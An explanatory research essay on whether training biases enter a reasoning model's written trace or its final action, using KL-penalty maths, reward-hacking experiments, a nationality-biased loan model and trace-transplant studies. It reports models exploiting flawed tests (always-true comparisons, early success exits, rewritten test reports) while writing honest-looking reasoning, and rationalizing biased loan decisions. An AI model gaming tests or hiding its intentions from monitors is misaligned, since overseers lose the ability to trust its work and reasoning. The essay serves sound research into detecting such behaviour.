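When neither part is zero, their sizes are much less informative. Suppose training makes a model always write "thus" where it used to choose evenly between "thus" and "so". Each such choice adds $\ln 2\approx0.69$ to the divergence, and ten of them add 6.9, without necessarily affecting any action. Suppose training also raises the probability of an exploit after the same trace from 1 percent to 99 percent. This reverses the model's behaviour but adds only 4.5. Judging by size, training mostly changed the reasoning, although all of the change in behaviour came from the action step. Traces are also often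 much longer than actions, so small changes in wording have more chances to add up.

Conversely, a small change in the trace can have a large effect. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared Qwen2.5-32B before and after two kinds of reinforcement learning on mathematics. The team measured the change at each token position with Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL that can't exceed $\ln 2$. On competition problems, more than 83 percent of positions showed almost no divergence after one kind of training, and more than 98 percent after the other. The team then let one model write while the other chose a few of the tokens. A small fraction of tokens from the trained model was enough to recover its gains in text written mostly by the starting model, and a similarly small number of tokens from the starting model was enough to erase those gains in text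 written mostly by the trained model.

The experiment used mathematics problems, where a single wrong step can ruin a solution, and a biased recommendation may work differently. But it still shows that we can't find the cause of a behaviour by looking for the part of the text that changed most. The second part of the divergence is also limited, because it covers only traces that the trained model writes. If the model has stopped writing fair traces, it doesn't measure how the model would act after one.

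### A penalty that keeps the reasoning in place

Developers often subtract a multiple $\beta$ of the KL divergence from the reward, partly to keep the model's text readable. On average, this is the same as giving every token an extra reward of

$$-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_0(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

Even if a developer scores only the final action, this penalty also trains the reasoning, because it reduces the reward for reasoning tokens to which the starting model assigns low probability.

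The chain rule shows how the penalty could affect a model that is learning an exploit. If the model plans the exploit openly, most of the penalty comes from the unusual trace, and the exploit adds little because it follows naturally from the plan. If the model writes an ordinary attempt at the problem and then puts the exploit in its code, most of the penalty comes from the code. The total penalty is lower for whichever combination of trace and code was more likely under the starting model.

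Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute first noticed such an effect in March 2026. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, they trained open models on programming problems whose tests had three known weaknesses. A model could make every comparison return "true", end the program with a success code before the tests ran, or rewrite the test report to show a pass. In one setting, the prompt described these exploits and told the model not to use them. The reward weighted passing the tests at 4 and formatting the reasoning correctly at 1. Most of the models learned to use the exploits anyway. In some runs, the model worked on the problem honestly in its reasoning and then wrote code with an exploit, although the prompt also told it to keep its reasoning faithful to its output.

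In June 2026, the team published a follow-up on the penalty's role, which they call preliminary. They selected problems so hard that the model solved fewer than 2 percent of them, so exploits were almost the only source of reward. A second model checked each response for a mismatch, where the code used an exploit the reasoning didn't mention or the reasoning mentioned an exploit the code didn't use. The team trained Olmo-3-32b, a fully open 32-billion-parameter model, with three random seeds. It learned to hack with and without the penalty, but in all three seeds its reasoning matched its code less often with the penalty. Qwen-2.5-32b, trained with one seed, had a mismatch rate of about 70 percent without the penalty and nearly 100 percent with it.

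With $\beta=0.02$, the penalty made up only roughly 2 to 3 percent of the total training loss, and it didn't stop the hacking. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) similarly found that models that learned from a flawed automated judge exploited it to a similar degree at every penalty weight tried, from 0 to 0.1.

The team also measured the divergence separately on the reasoning and the code. The reasoning tokens stayed much closer to the starting model in the runs with mismatched reasoning than in runs where the team rewarded the model for matching its reasoning to its code. So the penalty seems to have kept the reasoning near its original form while the code changed. This points to a bias in the action step, because the starting model would rarely have followed reasoning about an honest attempt with an exploit.

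An informal test by a reader of the March post suggests the same thing. The reader completely removed the reasoning from one of the released models and found an exploit in all 20 samples. The model failed badly at solving the problem itself but still implemented the exploit correctly. In that model, the reasoning apparently helped with the honest part of the code but wasn't needed for the exploit.

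### Does the penalty explain the mismatch?

The team's preferred explanation is that the model could describe the exploit in its reasoning, but the penalty suppresses the tokens that would do so. We can check this against the mathematics. If the reward $R(a)$ depends only on the action, and the penalty covers the whole response, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(r,a\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(r,a\mid x)\,e^{R(a)/\beta},
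\qquad\text{so}\qquad
\pi^*(r\mid x,a)=\pi_0(r\mid x,a).$$

The second equation means that a fully trained model uses the exploit far more often than the starting model did, but the traces it writes before the exploit are the kind the starting model would have written before the same exploit. The penalty thus leads to hidden hacking only if the starting model's rare hacks mostly followed honest-looking traces. For example, if the starting model plans an exploit in one of 100,000 traces and carries out half of those plans, but uses an exploit after an honest-looking trace once in 10,000 responses, hidden hacks outnumber open ones by 20 to 1, both before training and at the optimum. This seems plausible for a model whose prompt forbids the exploits, and one could check it by sampling the starting model enough times. Without the penalty, open and hidden hacks earn the same reward, so the result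 depends on which one the model happens to learn first.

The team also tried applying the penalty only to the output tokens (the code), not to the reasoning. In theory, this should favour open planning, because the model can change its reasoning without penalty, and a trace that plans the exploit makes the exploit in the code less surprising. The mismatch rate fell by roughly half, to about 50 percent. The penalty on the reasoning therefore accounts for much of the mismatch, but something else must maintain the rest.

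The 70 percent mismatch rate for Qwen without any penalty supports the same conclusion. The team suspects that Qwen's earlier training on correct solutions gave it a strong habit of writing honest attempts. They also consider memorization, since the same three exploits worked on every problem and a model could learn to add one without thinking about the problem. They doubt this is the main explanation for Olmo, which learned the same exploits with matching reasoning when there was no penalty. Passing the tests earned a reward of 4, and deducting 0.5 whenever the second model found a mismatch brought the reasoning almost completely into line with the code. The penalty makes the hack visible to a monitor, but it doesn't show that the hack depends on the reasoning text, because a model could learn to report an exploit it would have used anyway.

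Hidden hacking is possible only if the model can produce the exploit without writing out a plan. The team tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini on several existing sets of tasks with known exploits. The models could almost always find the exploits without reasoning. This measures only ability, since these models usually wouldn't use the exploits. Harder exploits might still require written reasoning.

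Models whose reasoning matched their hacking had misalignment scores about three times as high as mismatched models on tests of other bad conduct, including framing a colleague and disrupting a monitoring system. One explanation is that a model that repeatedly argues for cheating learns a more general willingness to misbehave, while a model that adds a memorized exploit to its code learns a narrower habit. But Golechha and colleagues had warned in March that unfaithful reasoning can also make misalignment harder to detect, which would lower the mismatched models' scores. Their earlier results varied a lot between models and tests, so the threefold difference needs replication.

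### Which conditions favour which place

These experiments suggest that a bias is more likely to end up in the reasoning text if the model has to work out the rewarded action in writing, or if its actions already follow its traces closely when training begins. In both cases, writing a different trace is an effective way to earn reward. The bias is also more likely to end up in the text if the traces are free to change, and Jia and colleagues' results suggest that giving credit through the reasoning tokens increases that likelihood further.

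The action step is more likely to become biased when the rewarded action is short, simple and the same across many prompts, because the model can then learn it without a plan. A KL penalty on the reasoning also makes this bias more likely if the starting model rarely writes reasoning that would lead to the action. A strong existing habit of honest-looking reasoning has a similar effect, even without a penalty. Long training could too, if a direct link from prompt to action eventually replaces the written argument, but none of these experiments followed a model long enough to establish that.

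Howe and Carroll's choice tasks meet conditions for bias in the action tokens, since the rewarded option was always of the same simple kind, and for bias in the reasoning tokens, since the model wrote its reasons before recommending anything.

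## Freezing the reasoning and changing the prompt

An experimenter can locate the bias in a trained model by freezing a reasoning trace, changing the suspected cause of the bias in the prompt, and having the model choose its action again. If the action stays the same, the trace's text was enough to produce the effect. If the action changes, the prompt influenced it directly rather than through the text.

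Freezing preserves the words of the reasoning but not the internal state in which the model wrote them. The model processes the altered prompt and the old trace from the beginning, so it computes new activations at each word of the trace. If the original prompt had put the model into a state that favoured approving a loan, the model returns to that state only to the extent that the words of the trace recreate it.

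This makes freezing stricter than a measure that Jia and colleagues use for a similar purpose. They leave the prompt unchanged but block the answer tokens from attending to it. The trace tokens can still attend to the prompt, so their activations may carry information about it that isn't in the text. A decision stored in those activations would count as reasoning under this measure, but as a direct effect of the prompt in a freezing experiment. Jia and colleagues also found the measure unreliable when a model is nearly certain of its answer, as models often are after reinforcement learning.

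### A loan officer trained on nationality

*Do Models Say What They Learn*, which describes its results as preliminary, applied the freezing test to the model that learned to approve Canadians and reject Americans. This model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, is a mid-sized open chat model. It was instructed to act as a loan officer and judge whether each applicant was likely to repay. Training used GRPO with eight responses per applicant. Each response earned up to 2 points for a recommendation that matched the nationality rule and up to 1 more for being well-formed.

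Every applicant wanted $5,000. Incomes ranged from $50,000 to $65,000, and expenses varied around the applicant's income with a standard deviation of about $1,000, so most applicants had a small surplus or a small deficit. The finances therefore rarely gave a strong reason for either recommendation, and a model could usually find an argument for approving or rejecting the applicant.

The model learned the rule within about 150 training steps and followed it almost perfectly on 2,000 new applicants. The word "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 42.8 percent of its responses before training and 43.9 percent after. These mentions came mostly where the model restated the application, and never as a reason for the recommendation.

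The model's descriptions of people's finances did change. In one pair of test prompts, a 65-year-old administrator earned $63,265 and spent $64,355, and only his nationality differed. When he was Canadian, the model described the deficit as a minor concern and the loan as small compared with his income, and it approved the loan. When he was American, it described the same deficit as a sign of financial strain and the same loan as a significant portion of his income. Its reasoning also mentioned that he might soon retire, and it rejected the loan.

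The loan data were modelled on an earlier experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, in which nationality could affect the decision only through such descriptions. Their model first rewrote an applicant's profile without mentioning nationality, then decided from the rewritten profile alone. It learned to write favourable profiles for one nationality and unfavourable ones for the other. In the Qwen experiment, the model still had access to the nationality when it made its recommendation, so the descriptions may have had no effect on its choice.

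### Which reasons become more common

The same study trained models on other rules, based on gender, age, education, occupation or net income. The models learned nearly all of them, and the rates at which they gave the relevant attribute as a reason changed only modestly. The direction of the change was partly predictable. For each rule, the researchers looked at the untrained model's responses and computed the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no variables. Here the variables are whether the response used the attribute as a reason and whether its recommendation matched the rule:

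$$\phi=\frac{n_{11}n_{00}-n_{10}n_{01}}{\sqrt{(n_{11}+n_{10})(n_{01}+n_{00})(n_{11}+n_{01})(n_{10}+n_{00})}}.$$

$n_{11}$ counts the responses that used the attribute and matched the rule, $n_{10}$ counts those that used it without matching, and so on. After training, the model tended to cite the attribute more often if the correlation had been positive before training, and less often if it had been negative.

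This is what we'd expect from a method that gives every token in a successful response the same credit. It also helps explain why the nationality model never cited nationality, since training can't reinforce a reason that the model doesn't write. But the correlation doesn't show whether citing the attribute helped the model reach the rewarded recommendation or merely accompanied it. The evidence also comes from only a handful of rules and depends on a judge model's classification of what counts as using an attribute.

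The judge's opinion can mislead even when it is correct. One model learned to approve applicants whose expenses exceeded their income. It often cited net income, as a faithful model should, but it treated a $90 surplus as too small to support a loan and a $940 deficit as insignificant. The judge looked at one response at a time, so it couldn't detect that the model was using net income in opposite ways.

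### Swapping the nationality

For the freezing test, the researchers took 1,200 responses from the nationality model whose traces didn't mention nationality. They changed "Canadian" to "American" in the prompt, or the reverse, left the trace unchanged, and had the model give its most probable recommendation. About 85 percent of the recommendations stayed the same. If the recommendations had depended only on the prompt, nearly all would have flipped.

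With 1,200 cases, the sampling error is about 2 points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain the result. The reasoning text clearly accounted for most of the effect in these responses. The test also created the same combinations as a transplant, such as an American's application followed by reasoning written for a Canadian, so we can use the result to compare the direct and indirect effects defined earlier.

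Write $p$ for the share of Americans the model approves after a Canadian's trace, and $q$ for the share of Canadians it approves after an American's trace. Since the model otherwise follows the nationality rule almost perfectly, $p$ is approximately the indirect effect of being Canadian and $q$ the direct effect. If half the swaps went in each direction, then

$$\tfrac12 p+\tfrac12(1-q)=0.85,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p-q=0.70.$$

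The indirect effect is therefore about 70 points larger. The pooled figure doesn't determine the interaction, $1-p-q$, which is zero if $p=0.85$ and $q=0.15$, but $-0.30$ if $p=1$ and $q=0.30$. In the second case, a Canadian's trace would always lead to approval, while an American's trace would lead to rejection only 70 percent of the time. Reporting the two directions separately would distinguish these cases.

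Many traces nearly state the decision. The Canadian administrator's trace, for example, ends by suggesting that he is likely to repay on time, and a fair reader of that sentence would approve the loan whatever his nationality. So the 15 percent that flipped is rather a lot, and it suggests that training also put some bias into the action step.

Two features of the test could make the direct effect look smaller than it is. First, the researchers recorded only the most probable recommendation, so a swap that lowered the probability of approval from 99 percent to 51 percent would count as no change. Second, they left out traces that mention nationality. Excluding these was sensible because a trace about "the American applicant" would contradict a prompt about a Canadian, but the model may rely on its reasoning differently when the trace mentions nationality.

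The experiment used one 7-billion-parameter chat model and a bias that the researchers deliberately introduced. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looked for existing biases on a loan-approval task in two larger models, the reasoning model QwQ-32B and the chat model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Both had biases related to race or ethnicity that their responses rarely mentioned. An average of 0.2 percent of the chat model's responses mentioned its biases, as did 1.2 to 5.3 percent of the reasoning model's, depending on the kind of change to the application. Unmentioned bias therefore also occurs in larger models, though these rates don't show how the bias affected the decision.

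### The trace as a store for the decision

A commenter on *Do Models Say What They Learn* thought the 85 percent figure was less convincing than it looked, because the model may decide as soon as it reads the nationality and then write justifications for that decision. When it makes its recommendation, reading the decision from those justifications is easier than ignoring a few hundred tokens to find one word in the prompt. On this view, the trace stores a decision already made. The researcher who ran the experiments agreed and described the traces as "reliable caches".

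Freezing the reasoning can't rule out this kind of early commitment, which works through the text. The test does show that any early decision is weak once contrary text is present. When the model reads an American's application, any early inclination should be towards rejection. But when it then reads a trace written for a Canadian, it approves most of the time.

The commenter suggested letting the model reason further after the swap, to see whether it would recover the verdict that fits the new nationality. The researcher tried this by removing the marker that closes the reasoning section, so the model could continue or stop. The share of unchanged recommendations fell from 85 to 75 percent. In one case, the model had called the applicant's finances precarious in the frozen trace, which led to a rejection. It then added a sentence saying the income was relatively high and could support the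 payments, and accepted the application.

This example shows how little text it can take to reverse a verdict, but the cause of the reversal is less clear. The new nationality may have led the model to write a favourable sentence, which then changed the recommendation. Or the model may have been about to accept anyway, and the sentence only made the reasoning fit that decision. One could test this by freezing the trace with the added sentence and changing the nationality back. If the model still accepted, the sentence would be the cause. The 75 percent of verdicts that stayed the same are also hard to interpret, because the model could close the reasoning at once without reconsidering anything.

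In a harsher version, the researcher deleted the second half of each trace, leaving about 150 tokens, and let the model write the rest under the swapped nationality. Only about 37 percent of recommendations then matched the original. The retained half still had some influence, because a model that followed the new nationality completely would have kept almost none of the original recommendations. But this version no longer isolates the action step, because the model writes half the reasoning under the new prompt, and bias in that writing can cause most of the changes in recommendations.

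The commenter also predicted that the model would rely less on the trace with more training or noisier traces. But the pressure to stop relying on it almost vanishes once every response to a prompt earns the same reward, and this model was already right nearly every time. To create that pressure, the commenter proposed training with swapped traces. The model would start two responses to applications that differ only in nationality. At a random point, the experimenter would swap the two partial traces, let the model finish each one, and reward the recommendation that fits the nationality in the prompt. The model could then earn full reward only by learning to disregard the swapped-in text.

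Such training would show whether the model can learn to ignore its reasoning while still writing plausible excuses. It wouldn't show how the original model decided, because the training would change how the model decides, so the researcher saw it as useful mainly to someone who wants a model to ignore its reasoning. How fast the model adapted might be a weak clue. If it needed only a few training steps, a link from nationality to recommendation was probably already available.

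*Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) applies the same principle to biasing cues in the prompt. It trained Qwen3-4B on questions with cues such as a claim that most people favour an answer, and made the cues equally likely to support right and wrong answers. The model became more accurate when a cue was misleading, and training on claims of majority opinion also helped against appeals to authority. In the proposed loan training, the unreliable text would be the reasoning instead. In both cases, the reward discourages the model from relying on text that no longer predicts success.

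The arithmetic experiment by Jia and colleagues gives some support to the commenter's prediction about longer training. In that experiment, ordinary training shifted the model's reliance from the trace to the prompt. The shift appeared whether they tested the model by reversing the sign of the professor's guess, doubling it or replacing it with a random number. However, the model was much smaller, and the guess was a number it could copy. No similar measurement over time exists for the loan model, so its 85 percent describes one moment in training.

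### Moving a hinted trace, sentence by sentence

The loan experiment treats a trace as a single block, so it can't show whether the bias enters in one sentence or builds up gradually. To find out, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) reversed the design in *Thought Branches*. They moved traces written under a misleading hint, piece by piece, to a prompt without the hint.

The researchers used DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, a mid-sized reasoning model, and multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The hint was a remark that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. The model answered each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without. On 40 questions, the hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each of these questions, they picked one reasoning trace that led to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

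They then cut the trace after its first sentence, placed that sentence after the prompt without the hint, and had the model finish the response 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end. If $x^*$ is the prompt without the hint and $s_1,\dots,s_N$ are the sentences of the trace, the procedure estimates

$$f(i)=P(\text{hinted answer}\mid x^*,s_1,\dots,s_i).$$

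The value $f(0)$ is the rate without any borrowed text, and $f(i)-f(i-1)$ is the contribution of sentence $i$. With 100 samples per point, a rate near 30 percent has a standard error of about 4.6 points, and the difference between neighbouring points has a standard error of about 6.5 points. A small jump at one sentence could therefore be noise, but a rise over many sentences is much more reliable.

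The rate usually rose gradually along the trace, with no single sentence causing most of the increase. The model without the hint didn't immediately reject the borrowed reasoning as flawed. The hint also seemed to affect self-correction. Across all the traces that Macar and colleagues collected, the word "Wait", which such models often use when they start to question a step, appeared 30 percent less often in traces produced with the hint.

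The rising curve shows that the text favours the hinted answer strongly enough to sway a model that never saw the hint. If the hint had affected only the final answer, and the trace had supported a different one, the curve would have stayed flat. But the curve doesn't show that the hint put the bias into the text, because the researchers chose traces that ended in the hinted answer. A trace written without any hint that happened to end in the same wrong answer would also produce a rising curve, since its first sentences would leave the outcome open and its last ones would nearly fix it. The right control is a set of such traces.

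Other evidence does connect the text to the hint. *Unfaithful chain-of-thought as nudged reasoning* (Paul B, Macar and colleagues, 2025), an earlier account of these experiments, compared the probability of each sentence with and without the hint in the prompt. The sentences that most raised the rate of the hinted answer also tended to be ones the hint had made more likely. The drop in "Wait" is also evidence of this connection, since it comes from comparing hinted traces with unhinted ones.

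The transplant captures only the indirect part of a hint's influence, which comes through the reasoning text. Zaman and Srivastava measured both the direct and indirect effects on the same questions. Even for one kind of hint, the professor's opinion, which effect was larger depended on the model. The direct effect was clearly larger for Gemma 3 4B on two of three question sets, while the indirect effect was larger for Llama 3 8B on two. Often the text influenced the answer as much by making the other options less likely as by making the hinted one more likely.

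The larger reasoning model, Qwen-3-32B, produced a stranger result when the answer was in a metadata tag. When the reasoning it had written with the tag present was moved to a clean prompt, the hinted answer became less likely than before. The reasoning apparently countered the tag's influence. An experimenter who ran only the transplant would have concluded that the model resisted the hint, but the freezing test on its own would not have revealed this resistance.

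### Nudged reasoning

Macar and colleagues use the term "nudged reasoning" for traces that a hidden influence biases a little at a time. As the model writes, it repeatedly chooses which fact to recall, how to phrase it, and whether to go back and check. The hint makes choices that favour its answer slightly more likely. The trace can therefore reach a wrong conclusion even if no single step is a lie or a mistake.

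Paul B and colleagues illustrate this with a sentence that has a 5 percent chance of appearing without a hint and a 10 percent chance with one. Small shifts like this can have large effects. Suppose a trace has 30 places where such a sentence could appear, independently of each other, and three such sentences are enough to change the answer. Three or more would appear in about 19 percent of traces at the 5 percent rate and in about 59 percent at the 10 percent rate.

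*Thought Branches* found a similar pattern in a more realistic case of bias. Qwen3-8B read a résumé under different names and decided whether to invite the candidate to interview. The researchers grouped similar sentences from its traces and estimated how much each group changed the chance of an invitation. Sentences that raised the chance were somewhat more common for a Black woman than for a White man with the same résumé (a correlation of 0.25). In a separate regression, which sentence groups appeared accounted for an average of 77.5 percent of the difference between the two candidates, and the result was significant for five of the eight résumés.

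That percentage looks like the 85 percent from the loan study but is weaker evidence, because the regression only measures which sentences appear with which decisions and doesn't freeze the reasoning. A sentence such as "Therefore, the answer is no" predicts a rejection almost perfectly, but Macar and colleagues found that it has almost no causal effect, because the earlier text has already determined the outcome.

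Unlike a rationalizing model, a nudged model is still working out its answer, so it might reach a different one despite the bias. Macar and colleagues think nudging better describes what happens when a question includes a hint, partly because hints fail to change the model's answer more than 80 percent of the time. If hints usually fixed the answer in advance, they would change it more often.

The failure rate is a good argument against the view that hints always determine the answer. It is less informative about the transplanted traces, which come from the minority of cases where the hint succeeded. In those cases, a model that had settled on the hinted answer from the start could still write reasoning that builds toward it gradually. The curve $f(i)$ describes how a model without the hint responds to that reasoning, so its gradual rise doesn't show when the model that wrote the reasoning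 settled on its answer.

The same curve could be measured for the writer by leaving the hint in place, giving $g(i)=P(\text{hinted answer}\mid x,s_1,\dots,s_i)$. If the hint had fixed the answer, $g$ would start near 1 and stay there whatever the model wrote. If the hint only nudges the model toward the answer, $g$ should start lower and rise as the supporting sentences accumulate. The gap between $g(i)$ and $f(i)$ would measure how much the hint still directly affects the answer after sentence $i$. If $g$ starts low, the model might still commit to an answer at random in its first few words, in which case $g$ would jump early and then stay flat.

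A trained bias could nudge reasoning in the same way without any hint in the prompt. *Unfaithful chain-of-thought as nudged reasoning* mentions preliminary experiments with a model fine-tuned to answer "B" whenever a question contained the word "government". The model wrote reasoning that justified the answer. This model is closer to Howe and Carroll's models, whose preference also came from training. Its bias would be harder to study by freezing the reasoning, because the experimenter would have to find the trigger word before changing it.

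Nudged traces are also hard to recognise. In informal tests, smaller models identified no problems in hinted reasoning, and frontier models often agreed with it even though they could easily answer the same questions on their own. A simple classifier that only counted words separated hinted from unhinted traces with 65 to 75 percent accuracy, which is better than chance. One available cue was that hinted traces contain fewer words of doubt, such as "wait", "alternatively" and "maybe".

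## Giving one model's reasoning to another

Macar and colleagues could remove the professor's remark from the prompt and see where the reasoning led without it. When a bias comes from training, the prompt often contains no such remark. But the experimenter usually has a copy of the model from before the training, and can swap reasoning traces between that copy and the trained model while keeping the prompt the same.

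### Four combinations of trace and actor

The experiment could use a model like Howe and Carroll's, which learned to recommend the quick payoff, and the original model it came from. Both receive the same problems with the same constitution, and each writes a trace for every problem. The experimenter pastes every trace into both models, including the marker that closes the reasoning section, so the receiving model, called the actor, has to act straight away. The table uses invented numbers to show how often the actor's action breaks the constitution.

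| | Original model acts | Trained model acts |
|---|---|---|
| Trace from the original model | 10% | 25% |
| Trace from the trained model | 60% | 80% |

Write $v_{ij}$ for the rate with a trace from model $i$ and an action from model $j$, where 0 is the original model and 1 the trained one. Then

$$\text{Text effect}=v_{10}-v_{00}=60-10=50$$

$$\text{Action-step effect}=v_{01}-v_{00}=25-10=15$$

$$\text{Interaction}=v_{11}-v_{10}-v_{01}+v_{00}=80-60-25+10=5$$

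These are the indirect effect, the direct effect and the interaction from Pearl's analysis, with training in place of the change of prompt. They add up to the 70-point increase in the violation rate from training. In this example, most of the bias reaches the action through the text, which accounts for 50 of the 70 points, or 55 if we include the interaction.

An interaction of 5 points is too small to interpret, because its direction depends on the scale used. In percentage points, the trained model's trace increases violations slightly more when the trained model is the actor. In odds, it increases them slightly less, multiplying them by 12, compared with 13.5 (from 1:9 to 3:2) when the original model is the actor. The interaction would also be hard to detect, since a margin of error of 5 points would require more than 1,000 independent traces per cell.

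A large interaction can make the text effect misleading. Suppose the trained model breaks the rule 80 percent of the time whichever trace it gets, while the original model's rates stay at 10 percent with its own trace and 60 percent with the trained model's. The text effect is still 50 points, because it is measured on the original model, but the trained model breaks the rule just as often without its own trace. The action-step effect is now 70 points and the interaction is −50. Someone who ran only the two cells with the original model as actor would wrongly conclude that the text causes the trained model's violations. Running the trained model with the original model's trace would reveal the error.

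Even the rates from all four cells can't show when the trained model decided. If it chose an action before writing its reasoning, and that choice influenced the action through the text, the rates would be the same as if it had decided while writing.

No published study seems to have filled all four cells for a model that learned to rationalize under reinforcement learning. The closest studies fill only some of the cells or use models trained differently.

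### Exploit reasoning in a model that rarely exploits

For reward hacking, the closest work is *reward hacking indicators* from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that wanted to detect reward hacking before it becomes common. Its researchers used programming problems with flawed automatic checks, each with a hint that explained the flaw. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-OSS-20B, the donor, on problems followed by cheating solutions, with no reasoning in between. When the donor reasoned before answering, it still cheated about 34 percent of the time, and its reasoning generally showed that it planned to cheat. The researchers pasted the opening words of reasoning traces that led to successful cheating into a second copy, which had barely begun its own training.

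The second copy exploited the flaw in about 0.03 percent of attempts without any of the donor's reasoning, 4.1 percent after five words of it, and 18.6 percent after 100 words.

The donor's text can therefore produce exploits in a model that almost never writes them. But the experiment differs from the full design in several ways. The donor learned by imitation rather than from reward. The researchers used only traces that had ended in an exploit, which tends to overstate the text's effect, and the second copy wrote the rest of the reasoning itself. Most importantly, they didn't test whether the donor would still cheat when given an honest trace from the second copy.

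A text can also cause a behaviour that a model normally arrives at in another way. As the second copy continued training, EleutherAI searched the reasoning behind that copy's exploits for words such as "cheat" and "bypass". At an early checkpoint, 62.5 percent of 56 exploits had no such word in the reasoning, and their code looked like an honest attempt that happened to pass the flawed check. At a later checkpoint, only 16.7 percent of 192 exploits had no such word.

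Researchers have also run a similar half of the design to study ability. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model that keeps only the main component of the weight changes from reinforcement learning. When the researchers gave the opening tokens of that model's traces to the base model and let it continue, the base model performed significantly better. Here too, the base model was the only actor.

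### Returning a misaligned model's own traces

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which is called emergent misalignment. A small study on the forum LessWrong, *prefilling an emergently misaligned model with reasoning traces that produced misaligned answers*, took such a model and chose 300 questions that it had sometimes answered well and sometimes badly. For each question, the author pasted in four reasoning traces, one at a time, and sampled four responses to each. Two of the traces came from the same question and two from a different one. In each pair, one trace had originally led to an aligned answer and the other to a misaligned answer.

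| Trace the model received | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 55.3% |
| Same question, had led to an aligned answer | 54.3% |
| Same question, had led to a misaligned answer | 65.2% |
| Different question, had led to an aligned answer | 70.1% |
| Different question, had led to a misaligned answer | 69.9% |

The author reports a gap of 7.9 percent between the two same-question traces, but the table gives 10.9 points. This may be a typing error, since using 57.3 instead of 54.3 would give exactly 7.9. The traces seem to differ either way, because the 95 percent intervals for the two rows don't overlap.

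We can say more precisely what such a gap means. For one question, let $p$ be the probability of a misaligned answer after a particular trace. It varies from trace to trace, with mean $\mu$. If we pick traces by the answers they led to, then

$$\mathbb{E}[p\mid\text{misaligned}]-\mathbb{E}[p\mid\text{aligned}]=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{\mu(1-\mu)}.$$

The right-hand side is the share of the variation in answers that comes from which trace the model wrote. If the trace fully determined the answer, the gap would be 100 points. A gap of 10.9 points means that the trace explains only about 11 percent of the variation between good and bad answers to the same question. Most of the variation arises after the trace, while the model writes its answer.

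The 54.3 percent result comes closest to the deciding cell. The misaligned model was given a trace that had once led to an aligned answer, and it still answered badly more than half the time. But it had written that trace itself, so the bias may already have been in the text. The trace was called "aligned" because of the answer that followed it, and simple text classifiers had barely beaten chance at telling such traces from those that led to misaligned answers. A trace written by the model before its fine-tuning would have been a better test.

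The traces from other questions raised the rate by about 15 points, regardless of what they had originally led to. A trace on the wrong topic evidently disturbs this model by more than the effect the author was looking for. Comparing only the first and last rows of the table would have given a text effect of 15 points, but the same-question traces give a quite different result.

Pasting in a trace may have had some effect even when it came from the same question. If it had no effect, the rate without a trace should be roughly midway between the two same-question rows, near 60 percent, because the model answered badly a little over half the time. The actual rate was 55.3 percent. The author dropped responses that ran past the length limit, which might account for part of the difference.

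### Following an argument or copying a verdict

Pasted text had a much larger effect in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*. For example, models had to list the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, with an inserted line telling them to leave out Einstein. Across the 50 queries, the expected item appeared in over 99 percent of ordinary responses. DeepSeek-R1 included it 43.6 percent of the time when the line gave a mild reason for leaving it out, and 26.4 percent when the reason was absurd (that Einstein was human, and the writer hated humans). The two Qwen3 models included it between 7 and 14 percent of the time. The experiment had no neutral insertion as a control, but the disruption from inserting text would be unlikely to make models drop the specific item they were told to omit.

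Each inserted line contained a decision as well as a reason, and the quality of the reason made little difference to the Qwen models. The larger model complied about equally often with either reason, and the smaller model complied slightly more often with the absurd reason. Both apparently followed the decision without depending much on the reason. A rationalizing trace normally contains a decision too, so transplanting a whole trace may show only that models carry out decisions that appear in their own reasoning section.

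The position of the line also matters. When the researchers put the same instruction in the user's message, the model treated the omission as something the user wanted, but when they put it in the reasoning section, the model wrote about the omission as its own decision. A transplant therefore has to use the receiving model's reasoning format, or the model may read the trace as a document somebody has shown it.

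Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, in effect ran a seven-by-seven version of the design. Seven reasoning models wrote traces, and each model answered after the traces of all seven. One set of questions, MNLI, asked whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The researchers split the variation in accuracy between the source of the trace and the answering model. With complete traces, the source accounted for 99.5 percent of the variation. Its share fell to 65.2 percent when the last tenth of each trace was removed, and to 4.3 percent when the second half was removed.

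Much of the trace's apparent effect thus came from its closing lines, which often state the answer. The 99.5 percent is also a share of a fairly small spread, since the seven models' accuracies with their own traces ranged only from 61 to 69 percent. Chen and colleagues' analysis assumes that the effects of the two factors are additive and counts any interaction between them as part of the unexplained remainder. That remainder was tiny for complete traces but reached 17.5 percent when a fifth of the trace was missing.

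The spread of probability over the options still depended heavily on which model answered. Chen and colleagues compared each model's probabilities with the votes of 100 people per question. Even with complete traces, the answering model accounted for 83.3 percent of the variation in how closely the two matched. An experimenter who records only the top choice could therefore miss a bias in the action step that the probabilities would reveal. The loan experiment has this weakness because it counted only the most probable recommendation.

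*Reasoning that Travels* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined what a model takes from another model's trace. Three stronger models wrote solutions, and four weaker ones received the first tenth of each, then the first two tenths, and so on. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, the weaker models scored between 16 and 46 percent on their own. With complete traces, their scores were on average within 0.17 points of those of the models that wrote the traces.

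In one version, the receiving model had to answer immediately. Among the AIME problems where transfer succeeded, 94.5 percent of the first correct answers came only after the trace had stated the answer. In the other version, the receiving model could continue reasoning, and 88 percent of the first correct answers came before the trace had stated the answer. These incomplete traces supplied an approach or an intermediate result, and the receiving model completed the solution itself.

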